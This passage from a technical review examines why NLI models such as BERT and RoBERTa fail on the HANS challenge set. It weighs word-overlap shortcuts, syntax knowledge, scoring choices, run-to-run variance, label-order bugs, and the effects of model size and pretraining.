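From the third row on, the curve for a single model is flat, with balanced HANS accuracy staying between 50% and 51% while MNLI accuracy rises by more than 14 points.

The speed is surprising because a random sample of 32 MNLI pairs would usually contain no full-overlap pair. BERT probably learned the weaker link between overlap and entailment across the whole dataset, then extended it to pairs with full overlap. If so, the shortcut can form without the 2,158 supporting pairs, and it persists because there are too few counterexamples to undo it.

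Rajaee and colleagues also tried samples in which each label was equally common at each of four levels of overlap, which helped only somewhat. With the balanced sample of size 512, accuracy was 87% on the entailment half and 16% on the other half, with standard deviations above ten points on both. Label imbalance is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the samples are too small and the results too variable to be sure.

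### Whether the models lack the syntax

A model might also fail on HANS because it can't tell who did what to whom. For BERT, the main evidence against this explanation comes from subject-verb agreement. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, hid the verb in sentences such as "several herbs, including peppermint and caraway, have anti-dyspeptic effects" and compared the scores BERT gave to "have" and "has". BERT had not been trained for this task. On Wikipedia sentences with one to four misleading nouns between subject and verb, BERT-base chose the right form 96% or 97% of the time. On 383 pairs of grammatical nonsense sentences, where meaning doesn't help, it scored 83%.

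A model must identify the subject to choose the verb form. Yet the same BERT model, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that fine-tuning on a dataset so much smaller than the pretraining corpus erased the ability. They conclude that BERT most likely had the information, but that MNLI did not make clear how to use it for inference.

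Agreement is an indirect test, however. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, also used nonsense sentences and found that BERT did well on simple structures, but that its performance depended on the particular words once a sentence contained even one misleading noun. Goldberg's nonsense set included only 72 pairs with such nouns, so his 83% is weak evidence about these harder cases.

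Min and colleagues (2020) named the two positions. The "missed connection" hypothesis is that BERT has the necessary syntactic knowledge but doesn't apply it to inference, and the "representational inadequacy" hypothesis is that it lacks that knowledge. If the first is right, a few examples should be enough to correct the problem. Adding about 400 training pairs with subject and object exchanged brought BERT to 100% on the corresponding HANS items, but it reached only 13% on non-entailed passives even with about 1,200 added pairs. The missed connection therefore explains the failure on swaps well, but BERT may represent passives poorly.

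A small experiment on a newer model also suggests that models underuse the syntactic information they encode. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identifies attention heads (components that pass information between words) that help Gemma 3 1B link a displaced phrase to its place in the sentence. Multiplying their activations by 1.5 raised HANS accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, and weakening them lowered it slightly. The effect is very small, and the model was prompted with a few examples rather than fine-tuned on MNLI.

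### Whether the architecture is to blame

The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, so part of its failure is unavoidable. No training set could teach it to distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors", because it processes both as the same set of words.

ESIM and SPINN do receive word order, so their architectures don't make success impossible, but architecture still affects how well they do. SPINN, which works from parse trees, correctly rejected 29% of pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran", against 2% for ESIM. On sentences with "or", such as "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author", SPINN scored 20% and ESIM 3%. Both models had the same training data, so McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI contains some signal against the heuristics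 and that SPINN's structure helps it use that signal.

The advantage was narrow, since SPINN scored 3% on subject-object swaps and 0% on non-entailed passives, where a parse tree should also help. ESIM scored at least 99% on every part of HANS after McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to its training data, so it was capable of much more than it learned from MNLI. For models that can represent word order, then, the training data seem to be the larger problem, and architecture seems to affect how much they learn from a weak signal.

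### Whether HANS is simply unfamiliar

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, raise a different objection. Besides breaking the link between overlap and label, HANS's non-entailment items require a model to understand things like the passive voice or the word "probably", which Joshi and colleagues say are rare in MNLI. A low score might therefore reflect unfamiliar language as well as reliance on overlap.

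Joshi and colleagues start by distinguishing two kinds of misleading feature. Some are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, which can be replaced without changing the sentiment. Others, such as word overlap, are often *necessary* for the label but not *sufficient*. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor". They define the probability of necessity as the chance that the label changes when the feature does. From 20 examples that they labelled themselves, they estimate it at 0.7 for overlap and zero for an irrelevant punctuation mark. To test whether a model treats a necessary feature as sufficient, researchers must keep the feature and change the label, which means changing something else in the sentence. The score then also depends on whether the model understands that other change.

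To show the effect, they compared HANS with MNLI development pairs whose premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI high overlap, entailment | MNLI high overlap, non-entailment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

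RoBERTa-large appears to rely heavily on word overlap in one test and hardly at all in the other. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the size of a drop in accuracy on a challenge set is a poor measure of how much a model relies on the shortcut.

The comparison has a weakness because it uses pairs with more than 80% overlap, not just full overlap. One new word in the hypothesis can decide the label, as when "Two men in wheelchairs" becomes "Two women in wheelchairs", and a model can notice that word without understanding the syntax. Rajaee and colleagues separated full overlap from partial overlap. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI and tested them on human-written, rather than template-generated, pairs from SNLI, an older dataset based on image captions.

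| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |

BERT's scores in the first two rows are close to Joshi and colleagues' results on HANS and MNLI, respectively, but here both rows come from the same dataset. Most of the contrast therefore seems to come from moving to full overlap, and less from HANS's unusual sentences. Crowdsourced labels are noisiest in small groups like this one, so some of the apparent errors at full overlap may be wrong labels, but noise alone would hardly bring accuracy down to 13%.

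The weighted sum may explain why the step is so abrupt. Non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap make up at least 1.6% of the training set, so a model that got them all wrong would lose a noticeable amount of accuracy. The strict shortcut lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Training on MNLI therefore discourages the broad version of the shortcut but has little effect on the strict one.

This also explains why ordinary breakdowns of MNLI accuracy don't reveal the problem. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that BERT's accuracy on non-entailment development pairs was 85.5% when word overlap was above average and 84.6% when it was below average, so high overlap appeared not to reduce accuracy.

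Unfamiliarity also can't account for the simplest HANS items. "The doctors visited the lawyer" is a plain active sentence, yet BERT got every pair that swaps the subject and object of such a sentence wrong. Nor does unfamiliarity explain why the errors nearly always favor entailment, since a model confused by strange sentences could just as well answer "neutral". Joshi and colleagues' explanation is more convincing for passives and adverbs, and they are right that HANS scores mix several abilities. But MNLI's biggest gap is the lack of pairs with full word overlap in which the syntax, rare or common, rules out entailment. On that reading, their explanation is close to McCoy and colleagues', because in both a model that hasn't learned how a construction affects the label falls back on overlap.

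### What a score near 50% proves

We can learn little from a balanced score near 50% alone. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiment, BERT scored 55% before any NLI training, when it was right on slightly more than half of each set of items. After 32 examples it scored 51%, this time by answering "entailment" to almost everything.

Separate scores near 100% on entailment pairs and 0% on non-entailment pairs are much stronger evidence. A model built to use only overlap produces this pattern. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) tested a classifier with hand-designed overlap features, and it failed to recognise a single non-entailment pair in HANS. A model that always answered "entailment" would get the same HANS scores, but BERT can't be doing that, because it gets about 85% of MNLI's non-entailment pairs right. Some other property of HANS pairs,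 such as their short and simple sentences, could still trigger the answer. The SNLI results make this less likely, because the same failure appears there at full overlap and largely disappears when overlap is slightly lower.

A more direct test is to change the overlap and observe the model. In Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure, one language model rewrites an MNLI pair to remove a surface cue while keeping the relation between the sentences, and a second checks that the relation is intact. The researchers then measure how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with that cue falls. Nine of the ten cues they examined passed this test for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the procedure recovered the known overlap bias. Rewriting can alter more than the intended cue, but this is evidence that the models also use overlap on MNLI pairs, where the shortcut usually gives the right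 answer.

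## How scoring choices shape the curve

Ravuru and Srivastava tracked changes in a classifier's probabilities, whereas the HANS curve uses only whether each answer was right, averaged over 30,000 sentence pairs for each model. A scoring choice can create a bend that isn't in the models themselves only if it affects weak and strong models differently, because a choice that affects all models alike just moves the whole curve up or down.

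### From three labels to two

Models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, but HANS has only two. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction because many HANS pairs could be either. "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but most readers would assume the actor didn't, which suggests contradiction.

They took the model's highest-scoring label first, then counted neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. The alternative is to add up the neutral and contradiction probabilities and compare the sum with the probability of entailment. Suppose a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25:

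- Top label first: 0.40 is the highest of the three, so the answer is "entailment".
- Sum first: 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, which is more than 0.40, so the answer is "non-entailment".

The rules give different labels only when entailment is the top label with a probability below 0.5. McCoy and colleagues found little difference between them because their models almost always gave one label a probability above 0.5. In the cases where the labels differ, summing always changes "entailment" to "non-entailment". This can raise accuracy on the non-entailment half and lower it on the entailment half, and balanced accuracy changes only if the affected pairs are more common in one half. For models that often give no label a probability above 0.5, summing might slightly shift the point where accuracy starts to rise.

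A third option is to merge MNLI's neutral and contradiction labels before training. McCoy and colleagues tried this too. BERT's accuracy on non-entailment pairs fell from 16% to 4% for lexical overlap but rose from 16% to 20% for constituents. Averaging their results gives balanced accuracies of 50% for DA and ESIM, 52% for SPINN and 54% for BERT, all within about a point of the original scores.

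Two-label scoring has a larger effect on the horizontal axis. If researchers also score MNLI with two labels, confusing neutral with contradiction no longer counts as an error, and a model that always answers "non-entailment" gets about two thirds of the pairs right. The same applies to studies that ask a language model a yes-or-no question. Two-label results lie further to the right than three-label results for equally good models, so the two don't belong on the same plot. Within one study, though, a flat stretch of the curve stays flat even if the horizontal spacing of its points changes.

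Several recent studies still merge the labels after prediction, as studies did in 2019. They include Alavi and Zhang and Pavlick (2025), whose *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on MNLI. Differences in merging are therefore unlikely to explain why these studies' HANS scores differ from older ones.

Merging also biases random guessing towards non-entailment. A model that picks each of the three labels a third of the time is right on 33% of the entailment half and 67% of the non-entailment half. Bhargava and colleagues point out this bias and report the mean of the two accuracies, which is 50% for such a model. A model that gives every label a probability of exactly one third would score 0% and 100% under the summing rule, and the mean would again be 50%. Merging can't move the mean away from 50% for a model that doesn't distinguish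 the two halves.

Once a model does distinguish them, a preference for one label can change its score. In 2025, Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o sentence pairs with and without Abstract Meaning Representations (AMRs), which are graphs of who does what to whom in a sentence. Adding the graphs raised HANS accuracy from 82% to 87% but lowered MNLI accuracy from 91% to 75%. The researchers attribute the gain on HANS to GPT-4o answering "non-entailment" more often, because the graphs exaggerate small differences between similar sentences. So HANS accuracy can rise by five points without the model getting better at inference.

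### What one average hides

Let *e* be accuracy on the entailment half, *n* accuracy on the non-entailment half, *A* their mean, and *s* the share of all HANS pairs that the model labels "entailment", all in per cent. Then:

*e* = *A* + *s* − 50

*n* = *A* − *s* + 50

These formulas give the accuracy on each half of HANS from two commonly reported numbers. They produce the 97% and 7% mentioned earlier for Min and colleagues' ordinary BERT models, which scored 52% overall. When the researchers added AMRs to the input as text, overall accuracy fell to 47% and the models labelled 86.6% of the pairs "non-entailment". The formulas then give about 10% on the entailment half and 84% on the non-entailment half. The two sets of models differ by only five points in overall accuracy but make nearly opposite errors.

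*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) uses the HEUR score, which is accuracy on pairs consistent with the heuristic minus accuracy on pairs that are not, or *e* − *n* on HANS. HEUR can distinguish models that have the same balanced accuracy. A model with 100% accuracy on the consistent half and 20% on the other has a balanced accuracy of 60%, as does a model with 60% on both, but their HEUR scores are 80 and 0.

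Bandel and colleagues' own results include a similar case. They tested BERT-base on the lexical overlap part of HANS after one and six epochs of fine-tuning, and took medians over six runs.

| BERT-base | MNLI | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Balanced accuracy | HEUR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One epoch | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 | 93.7 |
| Six epochs | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 | 18.5 |

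Balanced accuracy rises by only two points, while the HEUR score falls by 75. After six epochs, BERT has largely stopped following the shortcut but has learned little to replace it. It answers "entailment" on 62.0% of the pairs where that is right and 56.5% of the pairs where it is wrong.

A low HEUR score therefore doesn't show that a model is competent, since the three-way guesser scores −33. When the halves are equal in size, HEUR is 2*s* − 100, a rescaled count of "entailment" answers. Describing a model requires both HEUR, which measures how strongly the model leans towards "entailment" on pairs with full overlap, and balanced accuracy, which measures whether it can tell the halves apart.

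A flat stretch of balanced accuracy could thus hide a large change in behaviour. Separate scores for the two halves rule this out for DA, ESIM and SPINN, which nearly always answered "entailment". Only the averages are available for Bhargava and colleagues' BERT-mini, BERT-small and BERT-medium, so these models may have begun to abandon the shortcut, though this is not very likely.

The average also weights 30 sentence types equally. A model that fully learns one of the 15 non-entailment types, with no change on the others, gains 100/30 ≈ 3.3 points. Small differences on the flat segment could therefore reflect real progress on a single sentence type.

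In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, BERT scored 12% on the non-entailment half and 0% on four types of pairs within it. Two of these types were subject-object swaps and passives. The third was pairs like "The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office." In the fourth, the hypothesis was the main clause of a sentence such as "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors helped the bankers." BERT never rejected the main clause, but it rejected the clause after "unless" about half the time.

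BERT was right on 39% of the non-entailment pairs with "and", but it also rejected 23% of the matching entailment pairs, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. → The secretaries saw the actors". Part of the 39% therefore seems to come from a tendency to answer "non-entailment" when the premise joins two nouns with "and", whether or not the hypothesis follows.

Several recent papers report accuracy on smaller groups of examples for this reason. Ravuru and Srivastava report that BERT scored 52.4% overall, but its accuracy on non-entailment examples was 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents. Alavi reports accuracy on the worst of the six combinations of heuristic and label. The best method on HANS in Alavi's comparison trains BERT alongside a classifier built to use HANS's heuristics, so that BERT learns what the classifier misses. It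 scored 69.8% overall but only 38.7% on its worst group.

Reporting only the non-entailment half would instead hide losses on the entailment half. Ravuru and Srivastava tested LEACE, a method that erases chosen information from a model's internal representations. It did well on non-entailment pairs, but accuracy on the entailment half fell to 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa. Every other method they tried stayed above 97% there.

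### Top labels and probabilities

Of all the scoring choices, keeping only the top label is the most likely to create a false bend. Suppose that models which are better at MNLI are also steadily less inclined to answer "entailment" on the non-entailment half of HANS. At each step, the average log-odds of entailment, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fall by one. Individual pairs vary around the average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and accuracy on the entailment half stays at 100%. With these invented figures, the scores would be:

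| Average log-odds of entailment | Equivalent probability | Non-entailment accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 98% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.1% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.3% | 51.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 15.9% | 57.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| −1 | 27% | 84.1% | 92.1% |

The first column changes at a constant rate, but balanced accuracy gains about one point over the first two steps and 34 over the last two. Some researchers explain sudden gains in the abilities of large language models in a similar way.

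A continuous score, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), would show early progress that balanced accuracy misses. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen entailment pair gets a higher entailment probability than a randomly chosen non-entailment pair. If a model gives 0.97 to every entailment pair and 0.90 to every non-entailment pair, its AUC is 100% because every entailment pair ranks higher, but its balanced accuracy is only 50% because it always answers "entailment". Models can therefore learn something relevant to HANS while their balanced accuracy stays flat.

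Researchers could check this easily if they kept the probabilities, but Hugging Face's script for HANS saves only the top label for each pair. McCoy and colleagues remark that one label usually had more than 50% of the probability. That doesn't settle the question, because in the first four rows of the table the model is changing even though the typical pair has an entailment probability well above 50%.

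The probit transform gives an indirect test of whether a steady change lies behind the bend. In the invented example, non-entailment accuracy is Φ(−*m*), where *m* is the average log-odds, so the transform recovers the steady trend. If the small BERT models also changed steadily, their probit values, estimated earlier, should rise from BERT-mini to BERT-medium, which scores almost four points higher on MNLI. They don't, but they rise by 1.5 from BERT-medium to BERT-base, which scores another four points higher.

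This suggests that using top labels doesn't explain the bend by itself. But the test isn't very precise, because it assumes normally distributed log-odds and perfect accuracy on the entailment half. If BERT-medium's accuracy there were 98%, its value would be −1.6 instead of −1.8. The test also can't include BERT-tiny, so a gradual change at the very bottom of the curve remains possible.

### Thirty thousand similar pairs

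HANS has three times as many pairs as the matched development set of MNLI, so its scores ought to be more stable. They are much less stable, as Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found when they fine-tuned each of several models ten times with different random seeds. They explain the instability by splitting the variance of accuracy into two parts:

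Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ)

Here *N* is the number of pairs, and *C*ᵢ is 1 if the model gets pair *i* right and 0 otherwise. The first part is the variance that would remain if every answer varied independently, and the second part comes from answers that change together.

For BERT on HANS, the first part alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 1.51. On MNLI the two figures were 0.18 and 0.24, so there the answers are close to independent. The ratio gives an effective test size:

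HANS: 30,000 × (0.10 / 1.51)² ≈ 130

MNLI: 10,000 × (0.18 / 0.24)² ≈ 5,600

In other words, BERT's HANS score varies between runs as much as it would on a test of about 130 independent pairs.

The templates are the main reason. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between answers, HANS showed clear blocks of pairs from the same template. A model that changes its mind about one subject-object swap is likely to change its mind about most of the others. Correlations also occur across templates. The two most strongly linked pairs in BERT's results were these:

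- Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited. → The author encouraged the lawyer. (entailment)
- The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager. → The senators supported the manager. (non-entailment)

BERT tended to get both right or both wrong, although the correct labels differ.

The instability varies along the curve. Zhou and colleagues compared each model's standard deviation on HANS with that on MNLI, after adjusting for test size. The ratio was 11 for BERT-base, 18 for BERT-large, 15 for RoBERTa-base and 10 for RoBERTa-large, but only 0.8 for ESIM. ESIM is on the flat segment, where a model that answers "entailment" to nearly everything gives nearly the same answers in every run.

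Correlated pairs therefore add little noise to the flat segment and a lot to the rising one. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Chance could easily create a small step or dip among the stronger models, or shift the place where the curve looks steepest, but it couldn't produce a rise of 30 points.

The score also depends on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, researchers evaluate. HANS accuracy fluctuates during fine-tuning while MNLI accuracy changes smoothly, so the best checkpoint for MNLI is often not the best for HANS. Zhou and colleagues set aside 20% of HANS for testing. BERT-base scored 61.6% on that portion when they chose the checkpoint by MNLI accuracy, and 64.3% when they chose it by accuracy on the other 80% of HANS. The standard deviation across runs hardly changed, falling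 from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

### Swapped labels

A balanced score of 50% can also come from a programming error. Lightrun's *Issue with HANS evaluation* reproduces a 2020 bug report by a user who had tested BERT and ALBERT with Hugging Face's example script. Every run gave exactly 0% on all three entailment groups and 100% on all three non-entailment groups. The user noticed the problem because a model that follows the shortcut should do the reverse, but the 50% average would have looked normal.

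A maintainer replied that he had forgotten a file header, and fixed it on 17 June 2020. The file history for Hugging Face's *Adversarial evaluation of model performances* (2020) shows two more corrections to the HANS code that summer. The first, on 24 June, addressed flipped classes for RoBERTa and the related model BART. The second, on 3 August, corrected how the code read the correct labels.

It is easy to flip classes by mistake because a model outputs a number for each class, and programs number the labels in different orders. In a discussion titled *id2label and label2id are incompatible with multi_nli dataset*, a user noticed that a RoBERTa model's label order was the reverse of the dataset's, and someone replied that the model had been trained that way. The Hugging Face code for HANS uses a third label order by default.

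| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI dataset | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI | contradiction | neutral | entailment |
| HANS code, default order | contradiction | entailment | neutral |

The corrected code swaps the last two labels for RoBERTa. Without the swap, it would treat RoBERTa's "entailment" as "neutral" and its "neutral" as "entailment". A model that always follows the shortcut would then score 0% on the entailment half and 100% on the non-entailment half, instead of the reverse, and its balanced accuracy would stay at 50%. A better model might correctly score 100% on the entailment half and 60% on the non-entailment half. Without the swap, its entailment accuracy would fall to 0%. Its non-entailment accuracy would be 40% if all its correct answers there were "neutral", and 100% if they were all "contradiction". Its balanced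 accuracy would therefore drop from 80% to between 20% and 50%.

This error would leave the flat segment unchanged and lower the rising one. If it affected every model, it would hide a real bend. It could create a false bend only if it affected the weaker models in a series but not the stronger ones, for example because researchers had combined results from different programs.

The same kind of mistake is easy to notice on MNLI, where a BERT model shared on Hugging Face scored 7% on the mismatched development set with the wrong label order and 84.44% with the right one. But a correct MNLI score doesn't guarantee a correct HANS score, because the two tests can use different code. *Fix two bugs* (Zhangyx, 2020) corrected the label order for RoBERTa on MNLI on 29 May, almost four weeks before the corresponding fix for HANS.

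The published curves don't show the pattern this error would produce. Tu et al. and Bhargava et al. report HANS scores between 73% and 82% for RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning, well above the 50% ceiling in the example. For BERT-base, Hugging Face's reference results are 97%, 99% and 100% on the three entailment groups and 20%, 4% and 12% on the three non-entailment groups. These six scores average 55%, the same as in McCoy et al.'s original experiment.

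## What pretraining and model size contribute

None of these scoring choices can explain a 30-point climb, so most of it must come from the models themselves. The models at the top of the curve usually differ from those at the bottom in three ways at once: they are pretrained, they learned from more text, and they are larger. Separating these effects requires comparing models that differ in only one of these ways.

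### Pretraining by itself

Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base with and without pretraining, and the pretrained model's balanced HANS accuracy was 12.6 points higher. But its MNLI accuracy was also almost 17 points higher, so we can't tell from this comparison whether pretraining helps on HANS in particular or only makes the model better at NLI in general. A fairer test would need a network without pretraining that scores about 84% on MNLI, but the best one so far, ESIM, scored 78%.

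Pretraining is clearly not enough, since the four small BERT models all had it and stayed on the flat segment.

### Larger models with the same text

The base and large versions of a model give the cleanest test of size, because their developers pretrained both on the same text. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS. These are their medians over six runs after one epoch, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two halves:

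| Model | MNLI | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-tiny | 64.0 | 99.9 | 0.2 | 50.1 |
| BERT-mini | 71.8 | 95.1 | 3.8 | 49.5 |
| BERT-medium | 79.0 | 84.6 | 13.4 | 49.0 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |

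BERT-large scores 24 points higher than BERT-base on the non-entailment half of HANS, and RoBERTa-large scores 72 points higher than RoBERTa-base, while MNLI accuracy rises by one or two points. RoBERTa-large also labels nearly all of the entailment half correctly, so it can tell the two halves apart.

Non-entailment scores are harder to interpret for models smaller than BERT-large. BERT-medium's 13.4% looks better than BERT-base's 3.6%, but BERT-medium answers "entailment" on 84.6% of the pairs where that is right and on 86.6% of the pairs where it is wrong. It rejects more pairs than BERT-base, but it is no more likely to reject a pair when rejection is correct. Balanced accuracy does not improve from BERT-tiny to BERT-base.

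The small models can drift a long way in this direction. After six epochs, BERT-mini scored 63.7% on the entailment half and 35.3% on the non-entailment half, and BERT-medium scored 70.8% and 33.7%. Their balanced accuracies were still only 49.5% and 52.3%. The small BERTs that Bhargava and colleagues tested had similar averages and may have drifted in the same way. Model size seems to matter less for dropping the shortcut than for learning a better method.

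The table also allows a rough comparison between the effects of model size and pretraining procedure. RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much text as BERT, and its developers changed other things too, including the length of training. On the non-entailment half, going from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base adds 6 points, going from BERT-base to BERT-large adds 24, and going from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large adds 78.

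Percentages exaggerate this a little, because they compress differences near 0%. Log-odds correct for that:

- BERT-base: −3.3
- RoBERTa-base: −2.2
- BERT-large: −1.0
- RoBERTa-large: 1.5

If the effects of model size and pretraining text added up, RoBERTa-large would be at about 0.1, or 52% accuracy. It scored 81%, so early in fine-tuning, size and pretraining text each seem to make the other more useful. After six epochs, the same calculation gives 90% for RoBERTa-large, close to its actual 92%. By then RoBERTa-base (76.8%) has overtaken BERT-large (68.0%), so whether size or pretraining text matters more depends on how long fine-tuning lasts.

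Larger models also do better on a task outside NLI. Bandel and colleagues also wrote ALSQA, a set of questions that reuse the words of a passage whether or not the passage answers them. They tested ELECTRA, another family of pretrained models, on deciding which questions the passage answers. After one epoch, accuracy on the unanswerable questions was 31% for the small version, 54% for base and 71% for large. Accuracy on the ordinary development set also rose, from 72% to 90%, so the difference was partly visible on the standard test.

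### Are larger models better at rare sentences?

Bandel and colleagues suspected that larger models already have their advantage before fine-tuning. Counterexamples to the shortcut are rare in MNLI, so a model that learns well from rare cases should benefit more from them. The researchers tested whether larger pretrained models predict unusual text better.

They took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles created in June 2022, after the models' pretraining. Three sizes of GPT-2, a model that predicts text from left to right, gave each sentence a probability, and the researchers averaged the three. They called the top 20% of sentences probable and the bottom 20% improbable. Then they measured the perplexity of BERT and RoBERTa on both groups:

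perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of words in the sentence, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to word *i* when only that word is hidden. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model typically gives the right word a probability of one half.

| Model | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 |
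| BERT-mini | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

BERT-large's perplexity is 4% lower than BERT-base's on probable sentences and 15% lower on improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the reductions are 8% and 33%. The larger models therefore improve mainly on improbable sentences, as Bandel and colleagues expected. They suggest that larger models may have more capacity to memorise, which would help with many kinds of rare text.

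Part of the contrast arises because the base models have little left to gain on probable sentences. Pretraining minimises a loss equal to the logarithm of perplexity. BERT's loss falls by about 4% on probable sentences and 7% on improbable ones, and RoBERTa's falls by 10% and 15%. The improvement is still larger on improbable sentences, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 4. The small changes on probable sentences are also uncertain because the published perplexities have only one decimal place.

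The rest of the BERT series fits the explanation less well. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, perplexity on improbable sentences falls by 79%, much more than between BERT-medium and BERT-large, yet balanced HANS accuracy doesn't change. If skill with rare text raises HANS accuracy, it must do so only above some threshold. RoBERTa-base also does better than BERT-base on HANS despite having higher perplexity on improbable sentences. This is weaker evidence, because the two models split text into different units and their perplexities are not directly comparable.

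A sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to syntax, such as an unusual name, and larger models are better at most things. The experiment is good evidence that base and large models differ before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that this particular difference produces the gain on HANS. Bandel and colleagues say they "speculate" about the link.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Bandel and colleagues gave every model the same training data and let MNLI accuracy vary. Liu and colleagues instead trained models on subsamples of MNLI or SNLI so they could compare them at equal ID accuracy. They used new learning rates and batch sizes for each subsample size. For any level of ID accuracy, they estimated how many training pairs a model needed to reach it (its sample efficiency) and how well the model did on OOD tests. These tests were HANS, MedNLI (medical sentence pairs), and whichever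 of MNLI and SNLI they hadn't trained on.

Among five BERT models from tiny to large, the larger ones needed fewer training pairs, but their average OOD accuracy in NLI was about the same as that of the smaller ones at equal ID accuracy. Among three RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more pretraining text reduced the number of training pairs needed and also raised average OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy.

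The result on size seems to contradict Bandel and colleagues, but it is an average over several tests, which can easily hide what happens on HANS. Liu and colleagues warn that results on individual tests often differ from the average. In sentiment analysis, for example, larger models were more robust on average, but less robust when trained on single sentences from film reviews and tested on whole reviews.

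The shape of the HANS curve also makes an effect of model size hard to detect. The BERT models from tiny to medium never leave the flat segment, so they are bound to look equally robust. Of the BERT models, only base and large get far enough along the curve for a comparison at equal MNLI accuracy to be informative.

Bandel and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of that kind, using runs of different lengths:

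| Pair with similar MNLI accuracy | MNLI | Balanced accuracy, lexical overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, six epochs | 84.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large, one epoch | 84.9 | 59.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, six epochs | 87.1 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, one epoch | 87.8 | 90.6 |

The large models are ahead by 7 points for BERT and 3 for RoBERTa, compared with 9 and 36 when both sizes had one epoch. For RoBERTa, most of the advantage of size after one epoch seems to come from the larger model reaching similar accuracy sooner, which is close to what Liu and colleagues mean by sample efficiency. For BERT, more of the gap remains.

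Matching models this way has a weakness, because the smaller models had six times as much fine-tuning. It can even reverse the effect of pretraining text. RoBERTa-base after one epoch and BERT-large after six both score about 86% on MNLI, but RoBERTa-base has a balanced accuracy of 55%, while BERT-large, which had much less pretraining text, has 75%. So the average result for text may not hold for every pair of models on HANS either.

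More pretraining text might help without teaching a model new syntax, by making it more likely to rely on the syntax it has already learned. Bandel and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Warstadt and colleagues, *Learning Which Features Matter: RoBERTa acquires a preference for linguistic generalizations (eventually)*, on how the amount of pretraining data affects linguistic generalisation. On most MNLI pairs with full overlap, the shortcut and a correct analysis of the sentence give the same label, so a model that has learned the syntax could still rely on either. If enough pretraining makes a model favour syntax, the model could represent who did what to whom long before its HANS score rises. This would fit the "missed connection" hypothesis about BERT.

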